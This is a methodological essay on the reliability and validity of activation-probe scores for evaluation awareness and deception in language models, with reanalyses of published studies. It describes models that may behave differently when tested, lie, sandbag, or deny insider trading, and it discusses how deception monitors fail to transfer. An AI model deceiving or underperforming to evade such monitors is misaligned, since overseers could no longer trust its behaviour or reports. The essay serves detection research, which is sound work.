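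Sanders (1991), in *Alternative solutions for optimization problems in generalizability theory*, uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to find the best continuous solution under a budget. For the design with new samples, the same inequality gives a simple rule for the number of samples per wording:

*n_r* = √[(*c*₁/*c*₁₂) × (σ²_mr + σ²_mwr,e)/σ²_mw]

This is 0.7 when a wording costs one unit and 2.3 when it costs ten, consistent with the table. The rule doesn't depend on the target, so a higher target only requires more wordings.

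For small models, the researcher's time is probably a bigger constraint than computing time. Noël ran his ten main models in about six hours on a single consumer GPU. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the forward passes could easily become the bigger constraint.

Unlike other probes, a difference of means lets researchers store the average activation for each framing and reuse it in any pairing, so Noël needed forward passes for only 12 framings to build his 36 directions. In the earlier invented example with two sets of framings, reaching an Eρ² of 0.80 would take 38 evaluation and 38 deployment framings if every evaluation framing is paired with every deployment framing, or 108 of each if every framing is used in only one pair. The first design has far more directions to score but needs about a third as many forward passes.

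### How many wordings Noël's data call for

Noël's own decision study has the same form, with blocks of scoring items in place of refits:

Eρ² = σ²_m/(σ²_m + σ²_mw/*k* + σ²_mi/*n* + σ²_res/(*kn*))

Here *k* is the number of wordings, *n* is the number of blocks, and σ²_mi is the interaction between model and scoring items. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the limits mentioned earlier are 0.021 from adding only items and 0.541 from adding only wordings, both below 0.80.

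The limit of 0.541 applies only while the item sample is fixed, and averaging over more items would raise it. With unlimited wordings, the only error left is σ²_mi/*n*, and a coefficient of 0.541 implies that this error is 0.85 times the variance between models. For a coefficient of 0.80, it can be at most 0.25 times that variance. Noël would therefore need about 3.4 times as many items, or nearly 1,400 instead of 400, and even then would reach 0.80 only with unlimited wordings.

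His figures imply that he would also need many more wordings, about 180 even with unlimited items, because the variance from the interaction between model and wording is about 45 times the variance between models. The ratio is this large because these four models hardly differ once their scores are averaged over wordings, and no practical number of wordings can reliably rank models that are so nearly equal.

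Noël gives three smaller figures, each based on different assumptions:

| Basis | Requirement for Eρ² = 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Differences between the Qwen2.5 models as large as published scores imply | About 9 wordings |
| The two sets of framings analysed as crossed | 56 evaluation framings |
| Variance components measured on OLMo-2 | 10 wordings |

Researchers are most likely to copy the figure of 9, which is probably too low. Published scores come from a single wording, so the differences between them include each model's reaction to that wording. Noël treats all of that variance as real differences between models, an assumption he calls charitable, and this makes the target too easy to reach. In the invented study, scores from one wording and one refit have a variance of 0.86 between models, of which only 0.40 is real. A researcher who took 0.86 as the real variance would conclude that 3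 wordings were enough, but 3 wordings give an Eρ² of only 0.69.

He adds that the charity is unnecessary, because the OLMo-2 components give 10 without it. That is true for OLMo-2, whose models differ more from one another on this score. But it doesn't justify the figure of 9 for Qwen2.5, where the measured components can't reach 0.80 with the existing items.

The crossed analysis requires more because new pairings don't add new evaluation framings, and the models differ mainly in how they react to these framings. A laboratory following this advice should therefore focus on finding new ways to present a test.

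None of the three figures covers implementation choices, such as which tokens to discard before averaging. Noël's coefficient is 0.526 when he holds the implementation fixed, but 0.041 when he generalises over these choices as well as over wordings and items.

### One model against a limit

Neither coefficient applies to a single model, so a comparison with a limit needs a standard error and an interval instead.

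The researcher can estimate both from the model's own table of wordings and refits. With only one model, σ²_w and σ²_mw merge into a single wording component, which in the invented study is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. In the same way, the refit component is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 and the residual is 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14. The standard error of the average score is

SE = √[0.40/*n_w* + 0.06/*n_r* + 0.14/(*n_w* *n_r*)]

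and the 95% interval is roughly the average plus or minus 1.96 SE. Messing builds intervals for benchmark scores in the same way, with components for items, prompts, judges and repeated runs.

Suppose the laboratory's limit is 1.5 and the model averages 2.0 over six wordings and three refits. The SE is 0.31, so the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and includes the limit. This design would give a Φ of 0.80 in a study of all eight models, but it isn't precise enough here to show whether this model exceeds the limit. The interval is slightly too narrow, because six wordings give only a rough estimate of the wording variance. Using the *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom widens it to about 1.2 to 2.8.

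To narrow the interval to ±0.5, the researcher would need 10 wordings with three shared training samples, or more than 100 wordings with one. If each wording has its own training sample, 10 wordings with one fit each are enough. The SE is also easier to calculate with this design. The ten scores are independent apart from their shared scoring prompts, so the SE is their standard deviation divided by √10.

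The researcher has to add the error from the scoring prompts separately. All ten probes score the same prompts, so the spread between their scores doesn't measure how much the average would change with new prompts. The researcher can bootstrap the scoring prompts, calculate the variance of the ten-probe average across the bootstrap samples, and add that variance to the squared SE.

If the laboratory defines its limit for six particular wordings, wording is a fixed facet. The SE with three refits then falls to 0.17 and the interval becomes 1.7 to 2.3, so the model exceeds the limit. This conclusion applies only to those six wordings.

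### Where 0.80 comes from

The target of 0.80 is a rule of thumb from psychological testing, and Noël calls it conventional. It is often traced to Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook *Psychometric Theory*, which suggested about 0.70 for early research, 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. The value has no special mathematical significance. Nunnally chose it partly because going much higher is often not worth the expense in basic research.

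Targets still vary. *Life satisfaction, psychological stress, and present-moment attention* accepts 0.75. Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 as its example of a target for AI benchmarks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*, a study of how supervisors rate nurses, one rater giving 11 ratings is enough to reach 0.70, but reaching 0.80 takes two raters and 24 ratings in total.

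If the effects are normally distributed and the coefficient is 0.80, repeating the study with new wordings and refits would change the order of about a fifth of model pairs. At 0.90, it would change the order of about a seventh. A reversal rate of a fifth may be tolerable in a survey of which model families deserve closer study, but it is hard to defend if a single comparison decides which of two models a company releases.

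The number of conditions needed to reach a target also depends on the objects being compared. Gui describes a 2019 study of automated essay scoring by Wilson and colleagues, in which two essay prompts per genre gave a reliability of 0.90 for most pupils, but struggling writers needed four or five. Similarly for probes, if the models in the invented study were more alike, so that σ²_m were 0.20 instead of 0.40, reaching 0.80 with three refits would take 10 wordings instead of 4. A laboratory that compares several fine-tunes of one model therefore shouldn't reuse the number of wordings and refits from a study of models from different developers.

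### Allowing for uncertain components

All these numbers, including the 4 wordings needed with three refits, are calculated as if the variance components were known, but the 95% interval for σ²_m in the invented study runs from 0.14 to 1.85. At the upper end, one wording would be enough for an Eρ² of 0.80. At the lower end, it would take 16 wordings with three refits, and no number of wordings would be enough with a single shared refit.

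A cautious researcher can plan for a low value of σ²_m instead of the best estimate. The one-sided 80% lower limit is 0.27, which requires 7 wordings with three refits. A design based on the best estimate of 0.40 has about an even chance of being too small, since the true value is about as likely to be lower as higher.

*Confidence Bounds and Power for the Reliability of Observational Measures* (2015) deals with the same problem in studies of classroom quality. It uses data from a preliminary study to simulate confidence intervals for the reliability of a later one, and the simulations allow for error in the estimated components. A researcher with probe data could do this as follows:

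1. Draw a plausible set of variance components from a Bayesian posterior or a parametric bootstrap.
2. Calculate Eρ² for each affordable design with that set.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Choose the cheapest design that reaches the target in at least 80% of the draws.

If no design does so, it makes sense to score more models next. With 40 models and the same mean squares, the range would narrow from 1–16 wordings to 3–7.

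Noël's requirements have the same uncertainty, since the Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 figures each come from four models. The 10 wordings for OLMo-2 could be several times too few. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports an interval too wide for such a calculation to settle much. Its coefficient of 0.251 implies that the error would have to shrink about twelvefold for the coefficient to reach 0.80. But the interval runs from zero, where no amount of averaging would help, to 0.879, where the existing design is already good enough.

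A decision study is usually more reliable for choosing which facet to increase than for choosing the exact number of wordings or refits. In 1,000 simulated studies under Messing's default settings, the decision study always identified the most useful change. Messing also found that a small pilot study of one dataset gave the same general guidance as a full study eight times as large. For probes, a pilot with a few models and about six wordings can probably show whether wording or refitting causes more of the error, but it would need much more data to show whether the final study needs 7 wordings or 16.

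The returns also diminish quickly. For a safety benchmark with 141 items, Messing compared the projected error and cost of 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeated runs, lowered it by another 5% at 120 times the original cost. A researcher who isn't sure how many wordings to use can therefore start with a moderate number, re-estimate the components from the results, and add more wordings only if the lower limit for Eρ² is still below the target.

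## Whether a dependable probe score measures the disposition

A probe score can be reliable, meaning it stays much the same across prompt wordings and refits, and still measure something other than the disposition it is named after. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that disposition.

The standard probe in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* was consistently wrong. At all five layers listed, it mislabelled between 94.3% and 94.6% of the reformatted deployment prompts and labelled none of the conversational evaluation prompts as evaluation. Rewriting deployment prompts in formal academic prose, without a benchmark format, made almost no difference. A G-study that varied only the layer and the prose style would have found very little measurement error.

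Rebuilding the probe with format and context separated removed most of this error, but the new probe may not detect context. All its deployment prompts, including the reformatted ones, began as ShareGPT conversations, while its evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so it may have learned to detect ShareGPT's subject matter instead. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation.

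### Control tasks and content-free directions

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check what a probe's accuracy means. The researcher trains one probe on the real labels and another on random labels, then reports the difference in accuracy, called selectivity. If the probe trained on random labels is almost as accurate as the one trained on real labels, the latter's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the property.

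A difference-of-means probe never trains on the labels of the scoring prompts, so Noël adapts the idea. He keeps the building prompts, the pooling and the choice of layers, and randomises only which prompt in each pair counts as the test prompt:

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two activations in pair *i*, and *s*ᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. If every *s*ᵢ is +1, the result is the ordinary probe direction. With random signs, the consistent difference between test and deployment mostly cancels out. Noël scores 200 of these content-free directions and calls their average score the floor.

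The floor is well above zero for two reasons. The score is the largest distance of AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so a chance departure in either direction raises it, and the search over layers picks the largest one. The two groups of scoring prompts also differ in so many ways that a random direction partly separates them. For a random direction, the expected squared distance between the group averages, in standard deviations, is roughly

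|δ|²/tr(Σ)

where δ is the difference between the groups' average activations and tr(Σ) is the total variance within the groups. If the groups differed along only one of a thousand equally variable dimensions, by one standard deviation, a random direction would have an AUROC of about 0.51. Noël's measurements predict 0.570, and the observed average at a single layer is 0.599.

The scoring prompts are so easy to separate because their wording differs. The test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment items are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when Noël shuffled the labels. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment.

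The word-count classifier's score of 0.993 shows that a direction could score well on this set without representing anything about being tested. It doesn't show that the probes rely on these words. Comparing the two is also unfair, because the classifier trained on the scoring set's own labels, which the probes never see.

Noël then compared the floor with the scores that Manek published for four Qwen2.5 models. Manek's released code has two ways of formatting the prompts, so there were eight comparisons. The content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published value. They exceeded it in two cases, both for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the published score was 0.190 and the floors were 0.220 and 0.203.

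The format also determined which models appeared to carry a signal. The smallest model's published score was 0.211. Its floor was 0.148 under one format, about two standard deviations below the score, but 0.206 under the other. One model exceeded its floor by two standard deviations with the system format, and two other models did so with the user format.

A high floor means this score can't distinguish a model that represents evaluation from one that doesn't, so Noël doesn't conclude that the models fail to represent it.

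### How subtracting the floor can raise reliability

One possible fix is to subtract the floor. This kind of correction raised Eρ² from 0.123 to 0.484 in Noël's seven-model analysis, although two models scored below their floors on average.

Subtracting a floor from each model's score can raise Eρ² without measuring the disposition any better. In the invented study of eight models, Eρ² for one wording and one refit is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.46), or 0.465. Suppose each model's floor, the score it gets from directions built with random labels, stays the same under every wording. Suppose also that the floors vary between models with a variance of 0.40, unrelated to the original scores. Subtracting them raises the variance between models to 0.80 and leaves the error at 0.46, so Eρ² rises to 0.635. The whole gain comes from the floors, which reflect how each model's activations happen to separate the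 scoring prompts.

Part of Noël's increase probably has the same cause. His corrected scores are still less misleading than the raw ones, because they show when a model has no detectable signal, but they can't rank the models below their floors. Falling further below its floor doesn't mean a model is less aware of being tested. Even the two Qwen2.5 models above their floors averaged less than one standard deviation above them, and Noël requires two standard deviations for a single direction.

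### Two published claims reanalysed

Noël also checked the trend with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. Larger models usually have more layers, and the best score among many layers tends to be higher by chance than the best among a few, so choosing the best layer could produce a trend by itself. Noël estimated how much this choice raised the score of each of the 15 models, allowing for the similarity between neighbouring layers.

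The gain from searching over layers made up 30% of the typical score but barely increased with model size. Subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.600 to 0.561, so the search doesn't explain the trend. Noël could not apply the stronger check with permuted labels because it would have required running models of up to 70 billion parameters again. With only 15 models, the 95% interval around 0.561 is also wide, from about 0.07 to 0.83, even if models from the same family are treated as independent.

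The trend also depends on leaving out the Qwen family, which Chaudhary and colleagues excluded because its scores didn't follow the pattern. They suspected contamination, meaning the models had seen benchmark items in training. Noël argues that contamination is a property of a checkpoint, so it should show up under any wording. In his data, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 wordings. Contamination could still affect some scores, but unusually high scores for small models under one wording are not good evidence of it.

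Manek's main claim concerns the layer where AUROC peaks, which in Qwen2.5 moves from 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model to 2% of the way through the 14-billion one. Noël resampled the scoring items and found that the peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median case and 83% in the worst. The AUROC curve is nearly flat at the top, so small changes in the items can move the peak a long way. Noël concludes that this design can't identify a shift in the peak's depth.

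That verdict may be slightly too strong for the largest shift, which covers 95% of the model's depth, more than even the widest range he found. A better test would recalculate the trend in peak depth for each resample of the items and check how often the trend keeps its sign. Noël agrees that peak depth may really change with model size.

Noël also found two released score files in which the layers and items appear to be swapped. The sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement the authors intended. He takes no position on this and has contacted both groups.

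### Correlations with behaviour

The most direct evidence of validity would be a correlation between probe scores and what models do. Unreliable scores weaken that correlation. Write the probe score as *t* + *e* and the behavioural score as *b* + *f*, where *t* and *b* are the universe scores and the errors *e* and *f* are unrelated to everything else. The errors add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between them, so

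observed *r* = true *r* × √(probe reliability × behavioural reliability)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.8. The table gives the correlation a researcher should expect to observe and the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

| Probe score | Reliability | Expected correlation | Models needed |
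|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study, one wording and one refit | 0.465 | 0.37 | 57 |
| Invented study, six wordings and two refits | 0.83 | 0.49 | 31 |
| Noël's Qwen2.5 models, one wording | 0.018 | 0.07 | About 1,500 |

With Noël's reliability, even a perfect relationship between disposition and behaviour would appear as a correlation of only 0.12. Finding no correlation with a single wording is therefore very weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

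For example, Manek also asked each of his 11 models directly whether the scoring prompts came from a test. The models' accuracy correlates at −0.09 with their peak AUROCs, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.54, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one in either direction. Manek warns that the answers probably depend on how he phrased the question, so the behavioural score needs a G-study too.

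The formula requires the reliability for the objects being correlated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* correlates each prompt's probe score with another model's rating of whether the answer mentions being tested. It compares prompts within a model, so it would need a coefficient for ranking prompts. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer in all six models, and in four of them the probe's highest correlation was below that of a random direction.

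The rarity of such remarks limits these correlations even if the probe works perfectly. If a share *p* of answers contains a remark, the rank correlation can't exceed √(3*p*(1 − *p*)). This maximum is about 0.41 for the model that mentioned testing most often (6.1% of answers) and 0.07 for the model that did so least (0.17%). Prompts that elicit more of these remarks would give a fairer test.

The same study found that adding the probe direction to the activations made four models talk more about being tested, by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This is evidence that the direction can influence the behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary differences along the direction predict which prompts will elicit the behaviour.

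Researchers sometimes estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This is risky when the reliabilities come from a few models, because a small error in a low reliability changes the estimate greatly and can push it above 1. The correction also fails if the errors in the two scores are correlated. For example, using the same unusual wording before both the probe reading and the behavioural test may raise both scores, which could make the observed correlation higher than the true one.

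### One disposition or several

Averaging over wordings can also make a score dependable even when the wordings measure different things. A pupil's average mark in mathematics, French and sport may be stable from year to year, but it doesn't measure a single ability. Noël's evaluation framings could pose a similar problem, since they describe different situations.

This objection has some support, since the part shared by all 36 wordings accounts for only 27.3% of the variance in direction. Averaging the directions would raise the shared part to about 70% of the average direction's squared length, because the parts specific to each evaluation or deployment framing would shrink by a factor of six. But the shared part could reflect official language rather than awareness of evaluation, since all the evaluation framings describe some kind of official procedure and all the deployment framings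 describe someone who needs help.

The researcher defines the universe score by choosing the population of wordings, so the average over that population exists and can be estimated whether or not it corresponds to one mechanism in the model. This is a good defence of the coefficient but a weaker one of the name "evaluation awareness", which suggests that the wordings have something in common beyond being on the researcher's list. If scores on oversight wordings predicted that a model would hide its abilities and scores on leaderboard wordings didn't, a single average would conceal that useful difference.

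The cosine between directions isn't the best guide to whether wordings agree. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared it with a version that weights each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it:

(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ)/√((*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so this is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. It explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Correlating the outputs of Noël's 36 probes across the same scoring items would therefore be more informative than the 27.3%.

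Ying and colleagues also found that probes can fail to transfer even when a single probe trained on all their datasets does well on each one. Their probes for five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and ethics, mostly transferred to one another, but the AUROC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They conclude that models have both general and specialised directions for truth.

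A joint probe could also succeed by adding up directions that each detect only one kind of lie. If factual lies differed from honest answers along one dimension and sycophantic lies along another, the sum of the two would detect both without any shared representation. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each worked across all the datasets, which makes the simplest version of this explanation less likely. A stronger test would be to train the probe on all the datasets except one and score it on the one left out.

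### Transfer between deception datasets

A probe that measures deception should also work on kinds of deception that were not used to build it. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this on four sizes of Gemma 3 with three datasets: answers to factual questions under instructions to lie, deception in role-play, and MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

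| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play → role-play | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Instructed lies → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |

The test dataset changes the ranking of the models as well as the level of the scores. The 27B model has the highest AUROC on role-play and the lowest on MASK, with probes built from the same data. Anyone comparing how deceptive models are should therefore treat the dataset as a facet, like wording.

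Several AUROCs are far below 0.5, which means the probe ranks deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. A score based on distance from 0.5 would rate an AUROC of 0.147 (distance 0.353) above one of 0.774 (distance 0.274).

In 29% to 41% of Kumar's instructed-lie examples, the model was told to lie but gave the correct answer. The 4B model's probe detected these failed lies with an AUROC of 0.999 and the successful ones with 0.998. The probe evidently responds to the instruction, or to an intention formed in response to it, rather than to whether the answer is false.

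Training on more varied text made the probes more robust, though much of the apparent recovery came from a change of layer. When Kumar asked the models to answer in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm, the 27B probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485. A new probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on four others. But it used a different layer, where a probe without the extra training already averaged 0.921 on the same four test styles, so the varied training added about 0.06.

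A probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a more general signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations during role-play. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a simulated trader was asked directly about insider trading and denied it, 0.706 on the trader's reports, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Restricting the probe to about 14 of the 100 main dimensions of variation in the role-play activations raised the AUROC to 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging.

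Finding those dimensions required labelled examples from the new datasets, so a researcher without such labels could not expect the same gains. When a language model chose dimensions from descriptions of the role-play examples alone, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.662. Several of the chosen dimensions seemed to contrast denial with admission. Denials are common in both role-play lies and insider-trading lies, so even successful transfer may partly reflect a shared way of speaking.

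*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports the clearest success. It used some prompts that instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive and others that only gave it an incentive, so that any lies were spontaneous. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies detected the instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on the instructed lies detected the spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918 at the best combination of token positions, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. This result is encouraging because a safety monitor needs to catch spontaneous deception, and the spontaneous prompts contain no instruction to lie that a probe could detect instead.

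The result covers one model, and both sets of prompts have a similar structure, with a scenario, a stated fact and a question about it. The agreement was also weaker for particular kinds of deception. A probe trained on instructed answers to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

Even perfect transfer can be weak evidence that a probe measures the disposition. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject detected lies about others with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six tests, but every dataset used the same template. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template and recommends testing the probe on another format.

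*AgentDecept* (2026) runs transcripts of Gemini acting as an agent through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probes GLM's activations for signs that Gemini falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, so the probe may be useful for auditing transcripts. But GLM only read the text, so the score can't measure GLM's own tendency to deceive. Detection was also much weaker than the AUROC suggests, since the probe caught only 18.9% of the transcripts that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns.
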